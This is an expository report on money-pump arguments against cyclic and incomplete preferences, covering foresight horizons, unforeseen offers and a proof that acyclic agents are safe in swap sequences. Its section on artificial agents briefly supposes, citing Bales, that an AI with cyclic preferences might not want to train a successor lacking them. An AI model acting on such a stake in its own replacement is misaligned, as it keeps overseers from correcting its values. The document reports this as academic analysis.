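*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, which needs only three choice nodes. The agent again starts with A, but accepting an offer ends the sequence and refusing one continues it.

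| Choice node | Agent holds | Exploiter offers | Agent refuses | Agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | Goes on to node 2 | Ends with A− |
| 2 | A | B | Goes on to node 3 | Ends with B |
| 3 | A | C | Ends with A | Ends with C |

The agent accepts the exploiter's opening offer, although it looks absurd to give him money for nothing. At node 3, the agent would trade A for C. At node 2, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at node 1 it is choosing between A− and B, and it takes A−.

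Strotz's consumer could protect a plan by removing his own later options. The agent at node 1 does much the same. It likes A and could keep it for free, but it knows it would trade A away later, so it pays for the offers to stop.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already come close to this pump. Its agent starts with A and can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A plus some money. A refusal ends the sequence. The agent's preferences are A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A+, so if it held C, it would refuse to trade it for A+. Foreseeing this, it would refuse to trade B for C, and so it keeps A from the start. It misses a free gain but loses nothing. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent ends up with a loss instead.

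### Trusting one's later self

Both pumps exploit an agent that uses backward induction, but only the Repeated Offers pump depends on the agent expecting to choose sensibly after making a mistake. Gustafsson illustrates this with an agent that thinks that if it accepted the opening offer and took C, it would foolishly refuse B twice and end with C. It thinks that if it refused the opening offer, it would choose sensibly from then on and end with B. It prefers B to C, so it refuses and is not exploited.

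The agent can have these expectations without thinking it will act irrationally while following a rational plan. It believes that accepting the opening offer would be a mistake, and that it would make the other mistakes only after that one. Rationality doesn't require an agent to trust itself to choose rationally after an irrational choice, so it allows these expectations.

The Upfront Money Pump avoids this difficulty because it is BI-terminating, meaning that at every node, the move chosen by backward induction ends the sequence. For such problems, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to be rational, at nodes it can reach without making a mistake.

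1. Suppose that refusing would be rational at both node 1 and node 2. Then the agent could reach node 3 without a mistake, and it would take C there. At node 2 it would expect this. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would not be rational after all.
2. Suppose instead that refusing would be rational at node 1 but not at node 2. Then the agent could reach node 2 without a mistake, and it would take B there. At node 1 it would expect this. But it prefers A− to B, so refusing A− would not be rational after all.

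Either way, refusing A− is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that accepting A− is rational for an agent that expects to take B if it refuses.

A similar argument for the Repeated Offers pump is incomplete. If refusing the opening offer is rational, the agent will go on to choose rationally and end with B. Showing that refusing is a mistake would require showing that accepting leads to A−. But accepting might itself be the mistake, and then we couldn't infer what the agent would do next. Rabinowicz thought any scheme for exploiting cyclic preferences would have this weakness, until the Upfront Money Pump changed his mind.

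Even the weaker assumption may be too strong for an actual agent. *Noisy Foresight* reports an experiment in which people made substantial mistakes even though they had to predict only their own later choices. In the model that best explained their behaviour, people expect to make more mistakes when the payoffs of their later options are closer together. Suppose an agent in the Upfront Money Pump is sure that it would mistakenly turn down B at node 2. It would expect to end with C, which it prefers to A−, so it would refuse to pay and would escape a pump that catches an agent confident of choosing B. If it only thinks that it might make this mistake, its decision depends on how it ranks gambles between B and C, which its cyclic preferences don't determine.

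Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss a pump, proposed by Tom Dougherty, that does not require the agent to predict anything. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to swap a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and, for a small fee, a unit of B for a unit of A. The agent prefers to accept each offer whatever it does about the others, so it ends with the units it started with, minus the fee. The pump works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and the agent's preferences for an extra unit don't depend on how many it already has. Many goods don't meet the second condition. For example, few people want a second professorship as much as the first. Accepting one trade also must not affect how the agent responds to the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this can be guaranteed, because accepting a trade might make the agent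 less rational later on.

### Agents that see one, two or three choices

Rabinowicz and Gustafsson wrote about agents that can see the whole tree. The calculation below, done for this report, uses the same trees but gives the agent a horizon of one, two or three choice nodes. The agent reasons backwards from the edge of its view, treating whatever it would hold there as final. It then makes one choice, moves to the next node and looks ahead again.

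In the Standard Money Pump, an agent with a horizon of one is myopic, so it makes all three trades and ends with A−. With a horizon of two, the agent at node 1 expects that if it took C, it would then trade C for B and end there. Since it prefers A to B, it refuses and keeps A. Its prediction is wrong, because at node 2 it would have noticed the offer of A− and stopped at C. With a horizon of three, it predicts this correctly and ends with C.

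In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with a horizon of one refuses A− and then B, because it prefers A, which it already holds. It then accepts C. With a horizon of two, the agent at node 1 sees only the offers of A− and B. It would turn down B to keep A, so it sees no reason to pay and refuses A−. At node 2 it can also see the offer of C. It realises that it would accept C, so it takes B to prevent this. With a horizon of three, it realises at node 1 that it would accept C, so it pays by taking A−.

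In the Repeated Offers pump, an agent with a horizon of one accepts every offer, since it always prefers what the exploiter is offering. With a horizon of two, the agent at stage 1 thinks that accepting will lead to B and refusing to C, so it accepts. At stage 2 it holds C and sees that accepting will lead to A− and refusing to B, so it accepts again, and at stage 3 it takes A−. An agent with a horizon of three also ends with A−, as Rabinowicz showed.

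| Horizon | Standard | Upfront | Repeated Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | C | A− |
| 2 | A | B | A− |
| 3 | C | A− | A− |

More foresight can make an agent with cyclic preferences exploitable. The Upfront pump exploits only the agent that sees all three choices, while the Standard pump exploits only the agent that sees one at a time. An agent with the acyclic ranking A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C would keep A in all nine cases. These results come from three small trees, and other trees could give a different pattern.

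The agent has no reason to regret any single increase in its horizon. In the Upfront pump, increasing the horizon from one to two changes the result from C to B, and the agent prefers B to C. Increasing it from two to three changes the result from B to A−, and the agent prefers A− to B. But it prefers C to A−, so the two increases together leave it worse off, and its preferences among the results of the three horizons are cyclic too.

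The agent can lose much more in a longer version of the Upfront pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe one in which the exploiter starts by offering A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for a cent less than that, and so on down to C for one cent. According to backward induction, an agent that would always pay an extra cent to move one step up its cycle should accept the opening offer. But it has to reason back through 100,000,002 offers to reach that conclusion, so only an agent with extraordinary foresight could lose the million. Suppose the agent has a shorter horizon and would pay at most $1 to have C instead of A. With a horizon of one, it refuses everything until it can get C for $1. Each additional node it can see makes it accept one offer sooner and pay a cent more, so with a horizon of 102 it pays $2.01 to keep A.

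An exploiter who knows the agent's horizon can choose a pump that works at that horizon. If he doesn't know it, he can use the Repeated Offers pump, which works at every horizon in the table. Rabinowicz's proof explains why, although he does not discuss short horizons. However many later offers the agent can foresee, it expects to accept them all, so it accepts the present one too.

Whether players can tell how far ahead their opponents look also matters in games between equals. In Heller's *Three steps ahead*, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma choose how early they will learn when the game will end. If the chance of discovering an opponent's foresight is neither too small nor too large, players who look one step ahead can coexist in a stable population with players who look three steps ahead. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) also studies games in which players are unsure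 how far ahead their opponents can see.

### What the agent assumes beyond its view

The agent in the table assumes that nothing will happen after the last choice it can see. Economists who model limited foresight have made different assumptions about what lies beyond the horizon. In Philippe Jehiel's model of a game in which two players take turns, each player correctly forecasts a fixed number of moves and maximises the average payoff over those moves, ignoring later payoffs. *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel 1998) studies how players might learn to make such forecasts. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel 2001), a player does put a value on what comes later, but the value varies randomly with the player's state of mind.

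Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, describes two other approaches. Gabaix and colleagues had people evaluate the rest of a problem as if it ended right away, which is close to the assumption behind the table. An earlier version of Rampal's model used the average of the best and worst payoffs. Ke's own model covers a whole family of assumptions. The agent reasons perfectly for a fixed number of stages, and beyond that it values a set of branches by a kind of average:

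U(a) = f⁻¹( (1/n) Σ f(U(aᵢ)) ).

Here a is a later choice with n branches a₁ to aₙ, and f is an increasing function that determines how cautious the agent is. If f is a straight line, the formula gives the simple average of the branches' values. Other choices of f move the result towards the value of the best or worst branch. One interpretation is that the agent has only a vague overall impression of the distant branches. Another is that it doesn't trust its later choices, so it treats them as random.

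An agent with cyclic preferences can't use this formula, because no assignment of numbers to A, B and C would represent its preferences. But it can make other assumptions about what lies beyond its view. Suppose it has a list of all the offers but can't work out how it would respond to the distant ones, so it assumes that it will accept them. The same calculation then gives quite different results:

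| Horizon | Standard | Upfront | Repeated Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | A− |
| 2 | C | A− | A− |
| 3 | C | A− | A− |

For example, an agent with a horizon of one keeps A at node 1 of the Standard pump because it assumes that taking C would eventually lead to A−. In the Upfront pump, it pays immediately because it assumes that it would accept B if it refused A−. This agent is never exploited in the Standard pump and always exploited in the other two pumps.

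A pessimistic agent does no better. Suppose it leaves its view only if it prefers every possible ending to what it could have for certain. In the Standard and Upfront pumps, it ends up with exactly the same options as the agent that assumes it will accept everything. (In the Repeated Offers pump, both moves at stage 1 lead out of view unless the agent can see all three stages, so this rule doesn't tell it what to do.)

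Whether more foresight makes the agent exploitable therefore depends on what it assumes will happen after the last choice it can foresee. It does if the agent expects to keep what it has, but not if the agent expects to go on trading or fears the worst. The last row is the same in both tables because an agent that sees all three choices has no later choices to make assumptions about. In both tables, the exploiter has a pump that works at every horizon, so his advantage doesn't depend on the assumption in the same way.

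Partial foresight can also hurt an agent whose preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent values distant branches by their simple average, as Ke's formula allows, and chooses between two doors. Behind the left door, it will choose between a box with prizes worth 0 and 6 and a box with prizes worth 1 and 3, and then take either prize from the box it chose. Behind the right door is a single box with prizes worth 0 and 4.

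If the agent sees only the choice of door, it values the left door at 2.5 and the right door at 2. It goes left, chooses the better box and gets 6. If it also sees the next choice, it values the left door at 3, the average of the better box, and the right door at 4. It goes right and gets 4. If it sees all three choices, it goes left and gets 6. So the agent does worse when it sees two choices than when it sees one, but seeing all three is at least as good as either. In the Upfront pump, by contrast, the agent with cyclic preferences did badly because it could see every choice.

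*Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) proves that an agent with limited foresight always weakly prefers a longer horizon if it doesn't become more pessimistic as it searches further. The agent searches a decision tree to a limited depth and estimates that what lies beyond is worth something between the worst and the best possible payoff. Its preference is based on how good its prospects look under these estimates, so a longer horizon can still leave it with a smaller prize. With the two doors, the agent's estimate of its best prospect rises from 2.5 to 4 to 6 as its horizon grows, while the prize it gets falls from 6 to 4 and then returns to 6.

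Diasakos also explains that an agent might stop searching because looking further ahead is no longer worth the effort. He infers how much the agent minds the effort from its choices. In one example, an agent can take a plan worth 5 that it sees immediately, or search three steps further and find a plan worth 11.25. If it takes the 5, Diasakos values the effort of searching further at 6.25, the difference between the two plans. An agent's horizon can therefore differ from one problem to another, and a large enough benefit will make it look further ahead. An exploiter who has measured the horizon in a trivial case might pick the wrong pump when more is at stake.

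### How a moving horizon changes the plan

An agent that looks again at every node may abandon its own plan even though what it wants hasn't changed. Ke gives an example in which the agent sees the present choice and the next one, and values anything further off at the simple average of the possible payoffs. One of its options is a certain payoff of 1.8. Another lets it choose at the next step between a payoff of 2 and a further choice among 0, 1.5 and 3. It values that further choice at 1.5, so it passes up the 1.8 and plans to take the 2. But when it reaches the next step, it sees that the further choice would let it get 3, so it drops its plan and takes the 3.

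In Ke's model, a distant choice never turns out worse than the agent assumed. The agent values such a choice at the average of its branches, and the average is never higher than the best branch. If the agent later drops its plan, it does so for something it values at least as much.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no such guarantee. In the Upfront pump, the agent with a horizon of two refuses A− at node 1 because it plans to turn down B and keep A. At node 2 it takes B, although it still prefers A. It could keep A by refusing both B and C, but it now foresees that it would accept C. In the Repeated Offers pump, the same agent first aims for B, then one stage later aims for A−. In both pumps, its plan changes because its view has moved forward by one choice.

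*Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025) builds the same kind of inconsistency into models of a whole economy. In one of them, households decide how much to save while the economy moves between good and bad times. The interest rate depends on how much everyone saves, so to predict it perfectly, a household would have to predict the wealth of all the others in every possible future. Households in the model instead predict the interest rate for a fixed number of periods and assume that it stays constant after that. Each time a period passes, they extend their forecast by one period and make a new plan.

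The households change their plans because their expectations are inaccurate. Strotz's explanation for abandoned plans doesn't apply to them, since they discount the future at a constant rate.

In the simulations, households assume that the interest rate will stay at the last value they can foresee, though Islah and Light note that households could use an average of past rates instead. More foresight makes the economy less steady. The standard deviation of total savings rises from 0.265 when households see no periods ahead to 0.324 when they see one and 0.377 when they see two. It is 0.483 in a standard approximation of full foresight. Households that see a change coming adjust their savings in advance, which moves the interest rate they are trying to predict. Their forecast errors therefore grow at first as they look further ahead, and are guaranteed to shrink again only as their horizon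 approaches full foresight.

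## Offers the agent does not know about

With more time or computing power, an agent with a short horizon could look further ahead, but it still wouldn't know what offers are coming. However carefully the professor reasons, he can't deduce whether the dean has a second contract to sell, so he has to guess unless someone tells him.

Limited foresight and ignorance of future offers can lead to the same choices. In the Standard Money Pump, an agent that looks only one move ahead makes all three trades, and so does a flawless reasoner that expects each offer to be the last. Better reasoning would have prevented only the first agent's loss, so the two losses may support different conclusions about the agents' preferences.

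### The same offers to three agents

Suppose three agents have the same cyclic preferences and reason flawlessly. Each starts with A and receives the Standard pump's offers of C, then B, then A−. All three know that a refusal ends the sequence. The first agent knows nothing else about later offers. The second knows that there will be up to three offers, but not what they will be. The third knows the whole decision tree.

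The first agent has no particular reason to expect another offer. If it treats each offer as the last, it ends with A−. The second agent has to guess what it does not know, and its result depends on those guesses. The third agent reasons backward from the end and stops at C.

| What the agent knows | What it expects after the first offer | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about later offers | No more offers | A− |
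| Up to three offers | Two offers it won't want | A− |
| Up to three offers | B, then an offer it won't want | A |
| Up to three offers | B, then A− | C |
| The whole tree | B, then A− | C |

If the second agent expects two unattractive offers, it takes C and plans to keep it. The offer of B surprises it, but it still expects nothing attractive to follow, so it takes B and then A−. If it instead expects an offer of B followed by an unattractive one, it thinks that taking C would leave it with B. It prefers A to B, so it refuses C and keeps A.

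An extra offer can hurt this agent even though it is free to turn the offer down. Once it holds B, it will want A−, but it would rather have kept C than end with A−. If it isn't sure whether it will be offered A−, it has to compare C with a gamble between B and A−, and its cyclic preferences don't determine which it prefers.

Knowing less can also protect an agent. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that expects each offer to be the last avoids paying, just as the agent with a horizon of one did.

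### Losing to someone who knows more

Gustafsson, citing Schwartz, defends the knowledge premise by arguing that losing to a better-informed exploiter need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a man owns a sealed envelope that he thinks is equally likely to contain $100 or nothing. He cares only about his expected winnings, so he values it at $50. A buyer who knows that it contains $100 offers him $60, and he accepts. The buyer then opens the envelope, shows him the money and offers it back for $99, and he accepts again. He ends up $39 poorer than if he had refused both offers, even though his preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. A buyer who didn't know what was inside could not have relied on this trick, because half the time he would have paid $60 for an empty envelope.

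A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Dutch book arguments usually require that the bookie not use evidence the bettor lacks. What people know about the bettor can also matter. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) discuss whether a Dutch book supports the principle that an agent's degrees of belief must match its estimates of its future ones. They trace the disagreement to agents that are uncertain of their own degrees of belief, and to whether one can take it as known that such agents reliably act on them.

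Briggs's alternative condition requires only that the exploiter behave as the agent expects. Suppose the dean has no plan and draws each offer from a drawer without looking. If C, B and A− happen to come out in that order, the professor loses to someone who knew no more than he did, so Schwartz's reason doesn't excuse him. Briggs's condition does, unless he expected those offers. Now suppose the dean has a plan and the professor has guessed it correctly. The dean still knows more, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but under Briggs's condition any loss would count against the professor. Gustafsson's full requirement, that the agent know the whole set-up, excuses him in both cases.

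Briggs's version arguably fits the purpose of the argument better, because an agent plans based on what it expects, whether or not its expectations amount to knowledge.

### Proof of irrationality or prediction of loss

If the agent can't foresee the offers, the Standard pump is weaker evidence that its preferences are irrational, because the agent can blame the loss on its ignorance. But the pump better predicts who will lose money. For example, a professor who knows about all three contracts stops at C, while one who learns of them one at a time may well pay.

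Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), a post, argues that no money pump shows that an agent must have complete preferences. The difference between the two uses came up in a discussion of the post. A reader described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no ranking between A and C, so its preferences are neither cyclic nor transitive. If the agent is offered a choice between A and C, it will sometimes pick C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B, and another penny to swap B for A. It ends up with A and two pennies less, when it could have picked A at the start.

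Thornley replied that an agent that knew about these offers in advance would treat its first choice as one between A and A minus two pennies, and would pick A. If it didn't know about them, he said, the loss need not indicate a defect in its preferences. But he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume agents would know about the trades in advance when predicting how advanced artificial agents would behave. Without that knowledge, the reader's pump seemed to work, so he tentatively suggested that there might be some reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences, though he mentioned that other considerations pointed the other way.

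The reader also found it odd that the agent with foresight would pay a penny to get A at the first choice, since otherwise it would end up two pennies down, yet would sometimes pick C when A was free if no further offers followed. The agent is therefore paying to avoid being given more options. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles on something it likes less than another available option.

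### Why an ignorant agent can be safe

An equally ignorant agent with transitive preferences would not suffer these losses, so ignorance doesn't fully explain them. Consider a swap sequence, a series of offers in which refusing always leaves the agent with what it holds. Suppose the agent has fixed, transitive preferences, faces no uncertainty about what the options are, and accepts only offers it strictly prefers to what it has. Then it can never end with a souring of what it started with.

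1. Call the agent's starting option x₀, and call what it holds after each trade it accepts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. It accepts only strict improvements, so x₁ ≻ x₀, x₂ ≻ x₁, and so on up to xₙ ≻ xₙ₋₁.
2. By transitivity, xₙ ≻ x₀.
3. Suppose xₙ were a souring of x₀. Then x₀ ≻ xₙ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give xₙ ≻ xₙ. But nothing is strictly preferred to itself, so xₙ is not a souring of x₀.

If the agent accepts no trades, it keeps x₀. In either case, it only needs to know what it holds, what is on offer and which of the two it prefers. Even if it has no memory of earlier offers and is wrong about how many are coming, an exploiter who knows all its preferences can't bring it back to a worse version of x₀.

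The proof needs only preferences without cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. If xₙ were a souring of x₀, the agent's preferences would form the cycle xₙ ≻ … ≻ x₀ ≻ xₙ. So any agent without a cycle is safe if it accepts only strict improvements. This includes the agent in Thornley's discussion, which would not swap A for C. It loses money there because it has to start by picking one of two unranked options. An agent that trades freely between unranked options can also lose in a swap sequence, by swapping A for B and then B for A−, unless it has a suitable rule about options it has turned down. An agent that has a cycle and accepts every strict improvement can be exploited, because the exploiter can lead it round the cycle and charge for the last step.

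The guarantee is modest. Suppose an agent holds A and will be offered D− and then D, both of which it prefers to A. If accepting D− ends the sequence and the agent doesn't know about the second offer, it will take D− and miss D, though it will still have improved on A.

The contrast with the cyclic agent doesn't prove that cycles are irrational either. Someone who loves mushrooms is easier to poison than someone who hates them, but loving mushrooms isn't irrational. A critic of cycles could answer that the mushroom lover gets something in return for the risk. But an agent that removed its cycle would also give something up, since it would have to abandon at least one of its preferences.

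### Where the protection stops

The proof assumes that an agent who refuses an offer keeps what he has. If the dean will downgrade the professor's contract unless the professor pays $20, the professor may sensibly pay even if his preferences are transitive. He ends up with A−, but the dean hasn't exploited him in the sense relevant to the money pump, because he couldn't have kept A by refusing.

New information can also undo the guarantee. The owner of the envelope preferred $60 to the envelope before he knew what it contained, and preferred the envelope to $99 once he knew. Each trade was an improvement according to his preferences at the time, but the two comparisons don't belong to a single ranking, so step 2 of the proof fails.

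With lotteries, an agent can lose even if the exploiter doesn't know the outcomes of the draws in advance. Suppose a woman prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Her preferences can be transitive, but they violate independence, the axiom that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their ranking. She holds a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. She pays $1 to swap it for a ticket that gives her an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 if the same draw succeeds. Her overall chance of $4,000 is then 20 per cent, which she prefers to her original ticket by more than $1. If the draw succeeds, she pays another $1 to swap the remaining gamble for $3,000.

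She now wins $3,000 in exactly the cases where her original ticket would have won, and she is always at least $1 poorer. The first draw changed what she held without her accepting a trade, which the proof doesn't allow for. If she had foreseen her second swap, she would have refused the first.

*Money pumping*, an informal post, claims that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they violate the axioms of expected utility theory. This fits the woman, who violates one of them. But the owner of the envelope can be exploited without violating any, so the claim also needs a condition on what the exploiter knows.

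### Will artificial agents avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*) asks whether money pumps can help predict the behaviour of artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to ours. He examines an argument that they can, and rejects all three of its premises. The first is that an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory is exploitable. The second is that developers will put so much work into making these systems competent that they won't be exploitable. The third is that knowing that a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility tells us something useful about what it will do.

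Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. His case against the second mostly weighs the benefits of protection against its drawbacks. A system loses nothing from a pump that nobody runs. To run one, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs access to that mineral. An exploiter can also use fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Bales grants that events could lead an agent round its cycle without any exploiter, but he thinks this would justify protection only against the sequences that are likely to arise naturally.

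Successful institutions can have exploitable preferences too. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then their three-person board has cyclic preferences, even though each member's preferences may be consistent. Bales infers that either the cycle does little damage or voting has advantages that make up for it.

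Protecting a system from money pumps also has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to improve the system at something else, such as finance. Satisfying all the axioms takes a great deal of computation if the system distinguishes many possible states of the world. And a system with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A might not want to train a successor without the cycle. If the successor preferred A to C, it would pay to replace C with A, an outcome the original system ranks lower.

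These points count heavily against predicting that AI systems will satisfy every axiom, but less against the narrower prediction that systems trading in unpredictable conditions will tend to lack cyclic preferences, because an agent can be safe in swap sequences without maximising expected utility. Bales himself accepts the weaker claim that exploitability may push these systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

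His objection to the third premise also affects the narrower prediction. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have cyclic preferences, or it may have wanted different things at different times. Any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can depend on details such as timing. Gustafsson blocks a similar move by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That may be a good way to judge what is rational, but a forecaster needs to know what the system will care about.

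A commenter on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a post announcing the paper, argues that the answer depends partly on who is making the forecast. An observer who can't exploit a system may do best to model it as a maximiser, even if its real workings are complicated and flawed. For instance, a weak chess player may have no better way to predict an above-average player's moves than to expect good ones. The commenter admits that this is a little circular, because the observer must first learn that the system isn't exploitable by some particular standard.

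Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes a much stronger prediction about large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. He argues that their choices between actions are bound to be intransitive, because picking the most likely answer differs from picking the most valuable action. He gives a similar example with beliefs, in which a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always outputs the likelier answer, it will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B". The same can happen with preferences. If a model gives equal probability to the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then it gives a probability of two-thirds to each of A over B, B over C and C over A, and will choose accordingly in all three cases.

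Goldstein's result depends on assumptions about an ideally rational model's probabilities. It applies mainly to separate prompts, and he accepts that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation. An exploiter would therefore have an advantage if they made each offer in a new conversation, since the prompt need not include the other offers. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous system.

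### Preparing for offers one cannot describe

The professor might know that the dean could offer him B but not how likely the offer is. Or it may never have occurred to him that such a contract exists, in which case he can't assign it a probability. Economists and philosophers call this second case limited awareness, and say that his awareness grows when he discovers the new possibility.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how such a discovery changes an agent's beliefs and preferences. The agent's attitudes to risk stay the same, and so do the relative probabilities of the events it already knew about. Suppose the professor thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the dean would offer C and a 40 per cent chance that he would offer nothing. If he then learns of contract B and gives it a 20 per cent chance, the other two fall to 48 and 32 per cent, which keeps their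 ratio at three to two. Philosophers disagree about whether these ratios should always stay the same after a discovery.

This tells the professor how to respond to a surprise only after it has happened. Karni and Vierø (2016) therefore let an agent assign a probability to discovering something it can't yet imagine, and a utility to whatever that turns out to be. Suppose the professor values contract A at 10 and C at 12, but thinks there's a 30 per cent chance that taking C will have some consequence he can't yet imagine, which he values at 2. Taking C is then worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, so he keeps A, even though he has no idea what the consequence might be. But he can't do this calculation if his preferences are cyclic, because no assignment of utilities fits them.

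An agent with cyclic preferences might still learn from experience. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from a puzzle about limited awareness. An agent doesn't control which possibilities occur to it, so every discovery is a surprise, yet people apparently learn to recognise situations where surprises are likely. After two unexpected contracts, the professor could come to expect more surprises from the dean's office and stop trading. He would then avoid the third offer, but he would also refuse harmless ones.

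An agent with transitive preferences needs no such caution in a swap sequence, as long as learning of a new option doesn't change how it ranks the old ones. Suppose the professor prefers B to A and trades A for B. The dean then mentions a fourth contract, and hearing about it makes the professor prefer A− to B. He accepts A− and ends up with a worse version of the contract he started with, although his ranking was transitive at every moment. Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that new options can change preferences in this way. Gustafsson replies that in his pumps the agent knows the whole problem in advance, but that reply doesn't apply when the offers are unforeseen.

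Karni and Vierø's 2013 model rules out this change with an axiom called invariant risk preferences, under which the ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. As Karni and Vierø later point out, this means we can infer something about an agent's new preferences from its old ones. The axiom also provides the fixed ranking that the proof about swap sequences requires. An agent that satisfies it doesn't have to imagine a contract in advance, as long as it can compare the contract with its current one when the dean offers it.

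## Remembering what was turned down

An agent without cyclic preferences is safe in a sequence of swaps if it accepts only offers that it strictly prefers to what it holds. But an agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, and it may be willing to swap one option in such a pair for the other. Unless it remembers what it gave up, it can then pay for something it could have kept for free, without ever trading against its preferences.

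### A pump for unranked options

*There are no coherence theorems* uses a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album to explain how unranked options differ from equally good ones. Suppose a woman owns the egg and a dealer has found her album. If she thought the two equally good, she would prefer the album if keeping the egg cost her a dollar. If she can't rank them, she may still have no preference when keeping the egg costs her a dollar.

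A is the egg, A− is the egg with a dollar less, and B is the album. She prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either. The dealer offers her the album for the egg, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer A to B. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer B to A−. She ends with A− when she could have kept A. Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

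The pump is non-forcing, which means her preferences also allow her to refuse at some point. Gustafsson therefore thinks it is a poor way to exploit someone, because she might stop at the album, and then the dealer has only exchanged one object for another.

But a dealer can improve his chances by repeating his offers. Suppose she forgets her earlier trades and tosses a coin whenever she can't rank an offer against what she holds. She loses the dollar a quarter of the time if the dealer makes each offer once, and about 99.8 per cent of the time if he makes each offer up to ten times. He can then offer the album with two dollars less, the egg with three dollars less, and so on. Each new offer is only a dollar worse than the last, so she still can't rank it against what she holds.

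It matters whether this shows her preferences to be irrational, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms of expected utility theory assume that the agent's preferences are complete. They don't apply to her unless he can first establish completeness.

### Keeping the status quo

She can avoid the loss without remembering anything by swapping only for something she strictly prefers. She then keeps the egg.

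Her choices under this policy form a cycle, although her preferences don't. If she holds A−, she keeps it when the dealer offers B but trades it when he offers A. If she holds B, she keeps it when he offers A. So she chooses A− over B, B over A, and A over A−. Someone who saw only these choices might infer that she has cyclic preferences, but nobody could pump her. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that incomplete preferences can lead to intransitive choices without exposing the agent to manipulation, but that keeping the status quo protects the agent only in simple settings.

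It can also make her miss a free gain. Suppose the dealer offers her the album for the egg and, if she accepts, will then offer her the egg plus a dollar for the album. She refuses the first swap and keeps the egg, although two swaps would have given her the egg and a dollar.

In other cases the agent holds nothing at the start, so a policy of keeping what it has gives it no guidance. Peter Hammond's Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson also discusses, begins with a choice between two doors. Behind the left door, the agent can take A− or B. Behind the right door, it can take A or B−. It may go left and take A−, though A was available on the right, or go right and take B−, though B was available on the left. People choosing between two holidays often start with neither, too. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari and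 has to make a sequence of choices involving them. He argues that such a person can still choose rationally over time, despite having incomplete preferences.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses the same policy in a dispute about value. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels claim that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Handfield thinks this would probably lead to scepticism about practical reasoning. He suggests instead that rational agents might regard some of the options as incommensurate in value, and that they can reasonably keep the status quo to avoid choosing badly among them. Such an agent could turn down a series of swaps without believing that betterness is circular.

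### A rule about refused options

Thornley's post proposes a more permissive rule: never choose an option if you earlier turned down one you strictly prefer to it. The woman can now swap the egg for the album. When the dealer offers the egg back for a dollar, she remembers that she turned down A, which she prefers to A−, so she keeps the album. If he offers her the egg plus a dollar, she can take it. The rule also works with the two doors. If she goes left, she has given up A, so she takes B rather than A−. If she goes right, she has given up B, so she takes A.

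Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can use backward induction. Suppose such an agent gives up A to reach a choice between X and Y. The rule could oppose its preferences only by excluding the option it prefers. Say that it prefers X to Y and the rule excludes X because A ≻ X. Then A ≻ X ≻ Y, so by transitivity A ≻ Y. Both options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given A up to reach them.

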